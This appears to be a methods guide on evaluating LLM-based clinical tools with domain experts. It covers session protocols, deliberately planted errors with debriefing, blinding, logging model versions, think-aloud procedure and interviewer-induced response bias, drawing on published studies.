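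Every expert should see the same demonstration. In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), 15 mental health experts watched the same walkthrough video before trying the tool. Those who came in person then used the working app, and those who joined remotely used an interactive mock-up. The researchers also interviewed the experts for 10 to 15 minutes before the video. This is worth copying because once people have seen a tool, they find it hard to describe what they would have wanted without it.

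### Choosing cases

Prepared cases let a team compare what different experts do with the same material. To avoid choosing cases that flatter the tool, the team can define a pool, such as every question that a hospital's drug-information service received last month, before testing the tool on any of them, and then draw cases at random. It has to keep every case it draws, including those the tool handles badly. If it does replace a case, it should say so and explain why.

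Cases that the expert brings reflect a real need, and the expert often knows the answer or has recently looked it up, so their judgement of the output is worth more. These cases can also reveal a mismatch between the tool and the expert's own records that the developers' data would hide. CarePre used MIMIC, a large research database of American hospital records. The two physicians from China said that their own hospitals' records were mostly free text and of much lower quality, so the tool might not be useful there right away. They inferred this, but trying the tool on one of their own records would have shown it directly. The drawback is that experts ask different questions, so a difference between their opinions may reflect only the difference between their questions.

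### Planted errors and debriefing

In a short session, the only reliable way to see how an expert reacts to a wrong output is to include one deliberately, as controlled studies have done. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones, so experience gave only partial protection. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much they contributed to the drop.

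*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians, which also used errors in three of six cases.

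An interview evaluation has no control group and needs fewer planted errors than a controlled study. One or two are enough to see whether an expert opens the source, hesitates, or reads the wrong answer aloud and moves on. If half the outputs were wrong, the expert's opinion of the tool would mostly reflect the planted errors.

The planted error should be one that the tool could plausibly make and that the expert could catch with the material on the screen. Published work on AI-written text offers plenty of models:

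- *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* planted fabricated citations, logical fallacies and evidence that did not fit the conclusion. The 639 participants caught 54% of the 12 errors on average.
- *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments* found a subtler kind. Asked about first treatment for a blood cancer, ChatGPT cited a real trial that had enrolled patients whose disease had come back or resisted treatment.
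- *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* examines summaries that claim more than the underlying study supports.

The best source of wrong answers for the prepared cases is the team's own testing. A stored answer that the tool really got wrong is more realistic than an invented one and involves less deception.

Planted errors belong near the end of the session, after free exploration and after the expert has said how far they trust the tool, because the errors will affect everything the expert does afterwards. Before the expert leaves, the interviewer should say which output was wrong, give the correct answer with its source in writing, and explain that many competent people miss such errors. Otherwise, a pharmacist could go back to the ward with a false belief about a drug. The interviewer should also use this debriefing to ask what would have made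 the error easier to notice, since the answer often leads to a useful change in the design.

### Showing a comparison

Experts often find it easier to judge a tool beside an alternative, as when the KNOWNET team showed GPT-4's answers to the same questions. Such comparisons should first control for order. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases without AI and then the same 40 with it on the same day, so any improvement could come partly from seeing the cases twice. With two tools, a team should use a different set of cases for each, and vary both which tool comes first and which set goes with which tool. This gives four arrangements, so the number of experts should be a multiple of four.

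*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted identical content more when it was labelled as human-written. In an interview, the more likely bias is towards the tool that the interviewer built. If experts are comparing only the text of the answers, the team can hide the sources by printing both answers in the same format, labelled A and B.

Hiding the source can expose differences that a labelled comparison might blur. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* reports a blinded comparison of 70 pairs of texts for consent forms, in which reviewers found invented content in 27% of the AI-written texts and none of the physicians' texts. They found omissions in 20% of the physicians' texts and 9% of the AI's, but that difference was not statistically significant. Wording can still reveal the source. Reviewers of the cancer summaries commented on flowery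 or generic phrases that they recognised as typical of AI. Asking experts at the end which source they think produced each answer is therefore worthwhile, because if most guess correctly, the comparison was not really blind.

Blinding fails when the expert operates both tools live, because the expert can recognize each tool from its screens. The team should then describe the comparison as unblinded and treat an expert's preference for the team's own tool with caution.

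### Fixing the model and keeping records

Unlike older software, a generative AI tool may change between the first expert's session and the last. The product name alone does not identify the model being used. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* points out that "GPT-4" covers several versions that perform differently, and that a tool may also contain separate models for searching documents. Only 23% of the trial reports it reviewed gave the AI's version. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* examined 246 radiology studies and found that 28% gave the exact version, 36% the date of access and 41% the full prompts.

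Using a model through its programming interface (API) is better than using a chat website, but it does not guarantee a fixed version. *Current Landscape and Future Directions Regarding Generative Large Language Models* warns that a provider can update the model behind an API without notice, and notes that chat products often run on variants of the basic model. An API lets the team set the temperature, which controls how much the wording varies between runs, while chat websites may not disclose it. The team should request a dated version, record it for every answer and hold all the sessions within a few weeks.

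*From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* lists what a reader needs to reconstruct an AI answer, and the list works well as a specification for the log. The items are the provider, model, version and date, the system instructions (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the complete prompts and conversation history, the sampling settings such as temperature, and the sources the tool searched. For a literature tool, the last item means a dated copy of the index of papers. The log should also keep the answer exactly as the expert saw it, with a time stamp that matches the recording.

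Even a fixed model can give two experts different answers to the same question, so experts who disagree about an answer may have read different texts. Showing every expert the same stored outputs solves this for prepared cases. Free exploration has to be live, but researchers can rerun the logged questions afterwards. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for cardiovascular imaging studies, asks researchers to say how they handled varying outputs, for example by reporting multiple runs. By the discovery formula, if a tool gives a wrong answer one time in five, ten new runs have an 89% chance of reproducing it at least once. An error that returns in most runs needs a different fix from one that appeared once.

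Some findings also stay valid longer than others. A confusing button remains confusing when the developers replace the model, but an expert's opinion of the answers applies only to the model that wrote them. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* recommends repeating the affected stages of an evaluation after a change to the model, the prompts, the search method or the target users. This takes much less work with a complete log, because the team can put the old questions to the new model and send an expert only the answers that changed in substance.

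### Patient data, consent and pilots

Real records make the most convincing cases but are also the hardest to use. Assor and Fekete had to run ParcoursVis inside the hospital's own secure computing environment, which not every physician could access, so experts could not just try it at their desks. They offer the public a version with ten million synthetic patients. The suicide-risk script uses a test account with data based on real patients. Simulated patients are another option. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), six clinicians interviewed a simulated patient, and four rated it moderately realistic, one slightly and one very. A simulated patient like this is adequate for testing an interface but may lack the contradictions and gaps in real records.

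A question typed into a commercial model goes to an outside company, so the invitation should ask experts to prepare questions about their cases in advance and remove names, dates and rare combinations of details. The interviewer should check the questions before anyone types them.

The consent form should cover the recording, the log, who receives the typed text and how long the team will keep everything. Rules on ethical review differ between countries. In the United States, the federal rules on human research, available in the eCFR, exempt many interview studies from most requirements if readers cannot readily identify the participants, or if disclosure of their answers would not reasonably damage their employability or reputation. Planted errors make the second condition harder to meet, because a recording of a doctor accepting a dangerous answer could harm the doctor. Under a related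 exemption for brief and harmless interventions, researchers may deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the study only if the participants have agreed in advance to being unaware or misled. Jones and colleagues used a consent form that said some deception was necessary and promised a full explanation at the end. An expert interview can use similar wording, such as "some outputs may be incorrect, and we will tell you which before you leave". This warning makes people slightly more alert than they would be at work, so the team will tend to underestimate how often errors go unnoticed.

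Before the first session, the team should run at least two pilots. A colleague can test the timing and the recording equipment. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study, piloted its questions with two machine learning researchers and left them out of the analysis. But only a domain expert can show whether the cases make sense. The two physicians in the ParcoursVis pilot could not interpret the "Waiting Area" category, since patients wait for many different things, so they struggled to reach conclusions they could act on. Clinicians who had helped to refine the tool already knew the limits of its data. If a pilot leads to changes in the protocol, its results should stay out of the main analysis, but the team should still fix any fault it reveals.

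### A 75-minute protocol

Suppose a team has built a tool that answers drug questions from the published literature, with a citation for each statement, and wants to know what faults hospital pharmacists encounter and how they deal with its errors. A week before the session, each pharmacist sends three recent questions from their work, without patient details. The team freezes the model version, settings and index of papers. It randomly draws prepared cases from a month of questions to the hospital's drug-information service, one for all the pharmacists to see and a different one for each pharmacist, and stores the tool's answers. It also picks one stored answer with a real error, such as citing a trial in the wrong group of patients.

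| Minutes | Activity | Purpose | Data recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Consent; questions about the pharmacist's job and use of chatbots | Agreement to recording and possible errors; background for interpreting remarks | Signed form, short questionnaire |
| 5–13 | First attempt, without help, on one of the pharmacist's own questions | Find out how a newcomer starts | Screen and voice, time to first answer, points where the pharmacist gets stuck |
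| 13–20 | The same 5-minute video for everyone, with two right answers and one wrong one; time for questions | Give all experts equal knowledge of the tool, including how it fails | Questions asked |
| 20–40 | Free exploration, thinking aloud, on the pharmacist's other questions; a check of one answer in their usual source; a rating of trust at the end | Find faults in realistic use; record stated trust before the planted error | Screen, voice, full log of prompts and answers, result of the check, rating |
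| 40–55 | Three stored cases, 5 minutes each: the shared one, the individual one and the wrong one last | Compare experts on the same material; observe reliance | For each answer, whether the pharmacist accepts, checks or rejects it, and which citations they open |
| 55–67 | Semi-structured interview, starting from difficulties the interviewer saw | Learn the reasons behind what happened | Recording and notes |
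| 67–75 | Debriefing: the error, the correct answer in writing, what would have helped; a last chance to withdraw data | Correct false beliefs; collect ideas for making errors visible | Recording, confirmation of consent |

The protocol does not include a comparison with another tool, because two sets of cases and a change of tools would take at least 20 minutes, and a team that wants to claim an advantage should run a controlled evaluation anyway. It also has no break after the video, so the exploration shows what people can do while the instructions are fresh. If an expert arrives late, the team can cut the individual prepared case first, then five minutes of the interview. The first attempt should be the last thing cut because it is the only evidence about untrained use, and the debriefing has to stay.

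## Running the think-aloud part

Once an expert starts using the tool, the interviewer has to keep them talking without steering them. This is difficult because some requests change how people think. The standard explanation is in *Verbal Reports as Data*, by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980). They propose that people can directly report only what they are currently attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. People can also retrieve some earlier thoughts from long-term memory, though less completely. If an interviewer asks for anything else, the expert has to work it out on the spot, and that work becomes part of the task.

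### Three levels of verbalization

Ericsson and Simon divide what people say while thinking aloud into three levels. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI tool for the paracetamol dose for a 20 kg child, and it answers 15 mg per kilogram, or 300 mg.

| Level | What the expert puts into words | What the pharmacist might say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thoughts that are already in words | "Fifteen times twenty, three hundred, yes" |
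| 2 | Thoughts in another form, such as images, which the expert has to translate into words | "That's more than one full syringe", while picturing the syringe |
| 3 | Reasons, feelings or other information that the expert was not attending to | "I believe it because it cites the children's formulary", after the interviewer asks why |

Level 1 talk should not affect the task. Level 2 talk may slow it down, because translation takes time, and some thoughts may go unspoken. Level 3 talk can change the task, since the expert now attends to things they would otherwise have ignored. Asking for reports of only one kind of thing can have the same effect, as in Ericsson and Simon's example of drivers who must report every traffic hazard they notice. An interviewer who says "tell me whenever you see something you don't trust" similarly makes a pharmacist look for problems.

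An early demonstration used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. In 1962 Gagné and Smith made some people state a reason for every move. Those people solved the puzzles in fewer moves than the others and later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey then found that people who stated their reasons silently also needed fewer moves. The improvement seems to come from having to find a reason, whether or not anyone hears it.

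### The classic procedure

The classic procedure is designed to keep people at Levels 1 and 2. The interviewer asks the expert to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without explaining it to anyone. For an AI tool, the interviewer might say: "Please use this as you would at work, and say out loud whatever goes through your mind. You don't need to explain anything to me. If you go quiet, I'll remind you to keep talking."

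Experts need practice at thinking aloud because people are used to explaining themselves to a listener. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend warm-up tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone doing this properly says things like "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty", which would explain little to a listener. If the expert instead says "first I multiply by 6, because that's easier", the interviewer can say that there is no need to explain and offer another task.

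In *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) had participants practice by multiplying 11 by 12, counting the windows in a friend's home, naming 20 animals, and taking apart and reassembling a pen. The windows task is good practice for Level 2 because most people picture the rooms as they count. A team testing an AI tool could add a practice task that uses a short AI answer on an unrelated subject.

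After the practice, the interviewer says only "keep talking", and only when the expert falls silent. Hertzum and Holmegaard waited 30 seconds before prompting. With a tool that writes long answers, the wait should depend on what the expert is doing, because most people need more than half a minute to read a 150-word answer. Sitting slightly behind the expert also helps, so that they talk to the screen rather than to the interviewer.

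### Whether talking changes performance

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, tested the theory by pooling 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud by itself had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. All kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

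Thinking aloud could still affect particular tasks even if its average effect is near zero. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment by Gilhooly and colleagues in which it lowered success on spatial problems but not on verbal ones. They also cite research showing that describing a face in words can make it harder to recognise afterwards. Fox and colleagues found no effect even after allowing for whether a task was mainly visual, so researchers still disagree. There is little reason to worry when a tool answers in text. If experts are judging an X-ray or a skin lesion, it would be safer to let them look in silence first and talk afterwards.

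In an experiment by Karpf that Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as 20 who stayed silent, but took about 50% longer. A team should therefore not present times from think-aloud sessions as the time the tool takes in practice. It should also expect experts to get through fewer questions during free exploration than they would at their own desks.

Interruptions can change the effect of thinking aloud. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 participants, mostly students, break four-digit codes by repeated guessing. Half of them thought aloud. During most tasks, a small matching exercise interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds, announced by a sound, a white square on the screen or both. Overall, the two groups broke a similar share of the codes, but when the white square was the only signal, the think-aloud group broke 63% and the silent group 39%. The think-aloud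 group also took longer to handle each interruption, 3.7 seconds compared with 3.4. A time limit on each guess made the task harder for both groups but did not change the effect of thinking aloud.

Hertzum and Holmegaard consider explanations that only partly fit these results. With 16 people in each group and many measures, the gain with visual interruptions may be due to chance. Interruptions are still worth planning for because they are common in hospitals. In a study of emergency departments that Hertzum and Holmegaard cite, physicians were interrupted an average of 16 times an hour, which would be 20 times in a 75-minute session. A quiet room avoids the problem, but if the team wants to know how experts use the tool amid interruptions, it should watch in silence and ask questions later.

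### Nisbett and Wilson's objection

A more basic objection is that people may not know why they do things. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published evidence from several settings that people were no more accurate than outside observers at identifying what had influenced their own behaviour. They concluded that people's explanations of their behaviour are often plausible theories rather than memories.

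Ericsson and Simon accept the findings but attribute them to the questions. The participants had never attended to the influences they were asked about, so they had nothing to remember and had to guess. Some questions were hypothetical, such as how people would have reacted to a story without certain passages. Ericsson and Simon argue that this problem does not arise when people report during a task, or just after it, what they are attending to.

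Thinking aloud can show interviewers what an expert noticed in an AI tool's answer, but it is less reliable for finding out what persuaded the expert. A pharmacist who looks at a citation and says "that's a 2009 trial" did notice the date. If the same pharmacist later says that the citations made the answer convincing, that is a theory about a cause. The answer's length or confident tone may have been more persuasive, even if the pharmacist never noticed them. To find out whether citations increase trust, the team would have to show some experts the answers with citations and others the same answers without them.

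The wording of the interviewer's questions also affects how reliable an expert's report is. "Did you check the date of the trial?" is the weakest question, because anyone can answer yes. "Did you check anything, and if so, what?" is better, since the expert has to supply the detail. But the expert can tell from either question that the interviewer expects checking. The best evidence is an unprompted remark such as "2009, that's before the new guideline", which would be hard to make without having looked at the date.

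### The case for asking questions

Few practitioners follow the classic procedure. In 2000 Boren and Ramey compared the theory with usability testing in practice and found that practitioners often intervened, for example by asking participants to clarify or reflect. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* reports an international survey from 2018 that found the same gap. Of the 169 respondents who used the method, 61% almost never held a practice session, 78% prompted participants during the task and 80% asked them to voice their feelings. Only 7% asked participants for nothing beyond what came naturally to mind.

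Boren and Ramey recommended restricting such questions, but *Usability Testing* notes that others value the extra information. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) explains that designers want to know why people behave as they do and how they feel about the product, and the classic procedure excludes much of this. The procedure is also hard to enforce, because participants know that the test is meant to assess the product and volunteer explanations and suggestions whatever the instructions. Domain experts are probably even more inclined to do this, since the team invited them for their opinions.

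Whether to ask questions while a clinician thinks aloud depends on the claim the team wants to make. Questions do little harm if the aim is to find faults in the screens. When a clinician frowns at a label, asking what is unclear may lead straight to a fix, and it hardly matters if the clinician then reads the next label more carefully. But questions are a serious problem when the team wants to observe how clinicians rely on the tool, because they can change how carefully the clinician reads, which is what the team is trying to find out.

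### Steps that experts leave out

Even a perfectly run session gives an incomplete record. With practice, people carry out steps without attending to the intermediate results, so they cannot report them. Ericsson and Simon contrast adding 3 and 4, where the answer comes straight to mind, with multiplying 17 by 45, which produces partial results along the way. An experienced pharmacist may recognise a dangerous combination in a list of medicines at a glance and say only "that won't do", while a student would work through the list aloud. Developers should therefore not assume that experts ignore information they never mention.

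Experts do some things automatically, but in their 1998 paper, Ericsson and Simon point to studies in which experts still planned, weighed up options and reasoned aloud on tasks typical of their field. Difficult or unusual cases are therefore likely to produce more useful talk than routine ones. The paper also gives a reason to use written cases rather than real consultations, since a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis in front of a patient would frighten or confuse them.

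### Asking afterwards

Evaluators can also wait until after the task to ask about steps that experts perform too quickly to describe. In retrospective think-aloud, the expert uses the tool in silence and then reports their thoughts, often while watching a recording. Hertzum pooled 29 studies that compared this with concurrent think-aloud, in which people talk as they work. With concurrent think-aloud, the tasks took longer but the whole session was shorter. With the retrospective method, people gave more explanations, described more problems and suggested more changes to the design. They also probably found the evaluator's presence more disturbing.

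Retrospective reports can be accurate about what people looked at. Hertzum describes a study by Guan and colleagues in which 88% of the screen elements that people mentioned matched the record of their eye movements, and only 3% were fabrications. This does not answer Nisbett and Wilson's objection, since it is easier to remember where you looked than to know what persuaded you.

The retrospective method works best for short tasks and for fast or visual work. It also suits studies in which the team wants to see behaviour unaffected by talking. The interviewer should ask about a particular moment rather than about habits. Ericsson and Simon praise a technique in which interviewers asked combat pilots to recall a time they had felt disoriented, and then to describe what they had seen, heard or felt. Similarly, "What were you thinking when you closed this paper?" is a better question than "How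 do you usually check answers?"

The best time to ask is less clear. Asking after each case helps because people forget details and confuse similar cases, but questions about one case can affect the next. Hertzum reports that in a study by Willis and McDonald, people who reported after every task worked more slowly and made more errors than people who reported at the end. With three or four cases, it is reasonable to wait until after the last one to replay the recording and ask.

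### Asking why an expert believes an answer

Evaluators will want to ask "Why do you believe this?" while the AI tool's answer is still on the screen. This is a Level 3 request. An expert who accepted the answer at a glance now needs a reason, and the easiest way to find one is to reread the answer or open a source. They may then catch an error that they would have missed at work. Ericsson and Simon add that such questions can act as hints about what is important, and that people may change how they approach later tasks so that they have the information ready. By the third case, the expert may be opening sources only because they expect the question.

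Nobody knows how large this effect is for AI answers. Explaining tended to improve performance in the studies that Fox and colleagues pooled, but those studies are older than today's AI tools. In some tasks, explaining may make performance worse. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment by Dickson and colleagues in which people fighting a simulated forest fire did worse when they had to state their reasons. Whether explaining helps or hurts, the session no longer shows what the expert would do at work.

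Asking only about wrong answers is worse still, because the question gives the error away. In a session with a planted error, such as the 75-minute protocol above, the interviewer should save questions about reasons until the expert has dealt with that error. This includes questions during free exploration, which comes earlier. Some situations are hard to handle without preparation:

| Situation | Tempting response | Better response |
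|---|---|---|
| The expert falls silent after reading an answer | "What do you think of it?" | "Keep talking" |
| The expert accepts an answer without opening a source | "Are you happy with that?" | Say nothing, note the time, and replay the moment later |
| The expert says "that's odd" | "What's odd about it?" | Wait, then "keep talking" if they fall silent; ask in the interview if it is still unclear |
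| The expert asks "Is this right?" | Any hint of the answer | "Do whatever you would do at work" |
| The expert cannot find a function | Pointing to it straight away | Wait a minute or so, then help and record having helped |

### Thinking aloud about sepsis treatment

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied how different kinds of AI information influence doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. They held 30- to 45-minute Zoom sessions with 25 clinical fellows, who have finished residency and are just starting to make treatment decisions on their own. Each fellow chose treatments for the same four complex patients, whose records came from a research database, and had an AI display for three of them. Depending on the display, the fellows saw unusual features of the case,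 predicted risks, what other doctors had done for similar patients, or a recommended plan.

The researchers asked the fellows to describe their thinking as if trainees were shadowing them. This wording encourages Level 3 talk, since teaching a trainee means giving reasons, and the fellows probably reasoned more fully than they would have alone. But they were also told to imagine preparing for morning rounds, where doctors present their plans to colleagues. For people who normally have to justify their decisions aloud, being asked to explain them may be closer to ordinary work than being asked not to. The instruction would suit a pharmacist checking a dose between phone calls much less well.

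Thinking aloud revealed influences that would not have been clear from the final decisions alone. One patient, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Every display for this patient mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid. Twelve of the 19 fellows who saw a display considered diuretics, and nine of the twelve gave them. Only one of the six fellows who had no AI considered them. One fellow who saw a display said, "I wouldn't necessarily have thought about" diuretics otherwise. All the fellows were told to think aloud, so talking cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, although it may have led more fellows in both groups to consider diuretics.

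Other findings depend on how accurately the fellows could report what influenced them. When a fellow agreed with the AI but denied that it had any influence, the researchers did not count the case as confirmation by the AI. Nisbett and Wilson's findings suggest that such a denial is weak evidence that the AI had no influence. The researchers also saw no influence from the display's list of features a patient shared with similar patients, and concluded that clinicians focus on anomalies. That may be true, but researchers using this method can easily miss an influence that nobody mentions.

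### Thinking aloud about hospital admission

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, stayed closer to the classic procedure. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real COVID-19 cases. AI models predicted whether each patient needed to be in hospital, and the clinicians saw three types of explanation. Two thought aloud in their usual workplace, speaking Italian so that their English would not limit what they said. The researcher stayed silent unless they stopped talking for about 10 seconds, but also encouraged them to voice feelings and impressions, which goes beyond the classic instruction.

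A strict ten-second waiting rule could interrupt someone who is still working out an explanation. On average, the two clinicians spent more than 30 seconds on one type of explanation, a decision tree.

Half of the AI predictions each clinician saw were wrong, meaning they differed from what doctors had decided at the time. The ten clinicians still agreed with 86% of the predictions. The two who thought aloud each agreed with nine out of ten, so each accepted at least four of the five wrong ones. The other eight agreed with 85% on average, so there is no sign that thinking aloud made people more sceptical, but two people are too few to be sure. The five wrong predictions always came after the five correct ones, which may have encouraged everyone to agree.

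The two clinicians' comments help explain the wider group's preferences. The emergency physician liked the decision tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. The infectious disease specialist missed being able to see the patient. Bergomi and colleagues also used the time spent on each explanation as a rough measure of mental effort. This is less reliable because, as they acknowledge, the clinicians sometimes talked about several explanations at once, which made it hard to tell where one ended and the next began. They suggest timing a separate group of clinicians who do not think aloud.

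## Writing the discussion questions and limiting polite answers

After the expert has used the tool, the interviewer can ask for reasons and opinions. Papers tend to quote these answers most, and politeness can easily distort them. A team can reduce the distortion by preparing the questions carefully and making it easy for the expert to criticize the tool.

### The order of the questions

An interview guide is the interviewer's prepared list of questions. A good guide starts with specific moments from the session just recorded, then moves to general judgements of the tool, comparison with the expert's current practice, and finally expected use. An expert who begins by calling the tool accurate may then pick out moments that fit that judgement and feel awkward about bringing up a bad answer. Starting with moments also lets the interviewer check later judgements against them. If a pharmacist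 spent three minutes looking for a citation and later calls the tool effortless, the interviewer can ask about those three minutes.

Two published guides show what this order would change. The first is for AICare, the decision-support tool for nephrology and obstetrics in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. It opens with general questions about ease of understanding, fit with daily work and likely benefits. The interviewer asks only later whether the clinician's judgement and the AI's prediction ever disagreed, and how the clinician handled it. That question would make a better opening. It is the best in the guide because it prompts the clinician to describe an event and what they did.

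The second guide comes from Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*. Sixteen health professionals in cardiac care reviewed a year of synthetic data on activity, sleep and blood pressure for fictional patients, with and without summaries by a language model. The questions cover impressions, then value and problems, then fit with the professional's own practice, which is close to the order above. But none of them is about a particular patient from the session. There are also 17 questions for a 15-minute interview, so the interviewer has to choose among them.

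For the drug-information tool in the 75-minute protocol above, a guide for the 12-minute interview could look like this:

| Minutes | Topic | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Moments | "Here you typed the same question three times. What were you looking for?" "Here you opened a paper and closed it again. What did you see?" |
| 5–7 | Judgements | "Which of today's answers would you not have passed on to a ward, and why?" |
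| 7–9 | Current practice | "Where would you normally have looked this up? What would you have found there that you didn't find here, and the other way round?" |
| 9–12 | Expected use | "Think of your last shift. Which questions would you have put to this tool, and which not?" |

During the session, the interviewer notes the times of moments to ask about. These should include the planted error and a correct answer, and the interviewer should ask the same question about both to avoid revealing the error. Questions about expected use come last because predictions are the weakest evidence. In the AICare guide, clinicians imagine that their department introduces the tool tomorrow. A question about their last shift ties the prediction to real work.

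### Leading questions and better ones

A leading question suggests its own answer. The accuracy example below comes from the AICare guide, and the other two are invented.

| Quality | Leading question | What is wrong with it | Better question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Do you think it could help you improve diagnostic efficiency and accuracy?" | "Yes" is the polite answer. The question also combines two qualities and asks for a forecast after only a few cases | "What would you change in this answer before giving it to a doctor, and what source would you use?" |
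| Usability | "Did you find the tool easy to use?" | It mentions only ease, and one word is enough to answer it | "How easy or difficult was it to find the paper behind an answer? Could you show me again?" |
| Trust | "How did the links to papers increase your trust?" | It takes for granted that trust rose and that the links caused it | "Which of today's answers would you have checked before using them, and which would you have used as they stood?" |

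Some leading questions are harder to spot, such as "How did the LLM-generated summary influence your interpretation of the data?", which Pakianathan and colleagues included. Someone who was not influenced by the summary has to contradict the interviewer to say so. Asking "What did you look at first, and what did you do next?" avoids this. Both guides include a question about whether the tool pointed out something the clinician might have missed, but neither includes one about whether it made the clinician overlook or misread something. The AICare guide handles trust better, because the interviewer asks for moments that built trust and then for moments of scepticism.

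Pakianathan et al. also had the interviewer ask how the expert's colleagues might react. This can make criticism easier, since the expert can attribute it to someone else, but experts can also be polite by attributing praise to someone else. One participant thought the summaries would be very useful to a doctor who had trouble reading graphs, then added that "for me, it wasn't that different". The interviewer should always follow up with "And for you?"

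Teams should publish their interview guides, because readers can't judge whether the questions were leading from a list of topics, such as the five in the KNOWNET study.

### How response bias arises

Response bias is a shift in participants' answers towards what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Psychologists call the cues that tell participants what the researcher hopes for "demand characteristics", a term Martin Orne introduced in 1959. Expert interviews contain many such cues. The team that built the tool sends the invitation, and a developer demonstrates the tool with visible pride. The developer often conducts the interview too, so experts who criticise the tool are criticising the interviewer's own work. Many experts also want the project to succeed.

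The researcher's script can also encourage polite answers. Before the AICare study's trust questionnaire, the researcher told clinicians that "trust is the foundation of human-AI collaboration in medicine". A clinician could reasonably conclude that a high score would be helpful. A more neutral introduction would be "We want to find out when people should and should not rely on this tool".

### An experiment with identical videos

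In *"Yours is Better!"*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured response bias by having an interviewer in Bangalore, India, show each of 200 men the same 21-second music video on two identical smartphones. She told them that one phone used "my new player" and asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. The order of the phones varied at random. Of the 200 men, 103 chose the interviewer's video and 41 chose the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, while 56 said that the two looked the same.

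Half the men drove auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis), and half were students at an elite scientific institute. Some met a local Indian interviewer, and others met a white foreign interviewer who needed a translator to talk to the drivers.

| Interviewer | Participants | Preferred interviewer's video | Preferred the other | Same | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, with translator | Drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
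| Foreign | Students | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Local | Drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Local | Students | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |

In a second experiment with 250 other men, the researchers made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither video as their own, 1 of 50 students and 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse one. When the foreign interviewer claimed the worse one, 10 of 50 students and 27 of 50 drivers preferred it. When the local interviewer claimed it, 18 of 50 drivers preferred it.

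The participants' reasons matter as much for expert interviews as the numbers do. One student watched two identical clips and praised the interviewer's for its better frame rate and clear resolution. Dell and colleagues think that many participants believed what they said and were not just being polite. So a detailed, sincere explanation from an expert is weak evidence that a tool is good.

The ratio of 5 probably does not apply to clinicians. A developer rarely has higher status than a senior doctor, and clinicians know more about drug doses than rickshaw drivers know about video players. The closest comparison is the local interviewer with the students, where the ratio was 1.7, which alone could be due to chance. Even a bias of that size would matter in a small study. If five people each stated a preference between two identical tools, all five would choose the interviewer's about one time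 in ten (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10), compared with one in 32 without bias. The bias could be larger in expert interviews, because Dell and colleagues' participants spent two or three minutes with a stranger, while an expert may spend an hour with a former colleague.

The word "new" may account for part of the effect. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, had 48 people compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair differed only in cosmetic details and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new". Participants who were keener on technology also showed this bias, so recruiting experts who know a lot about AI is unlikely to solve the problem.

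### Remedies for polite answers

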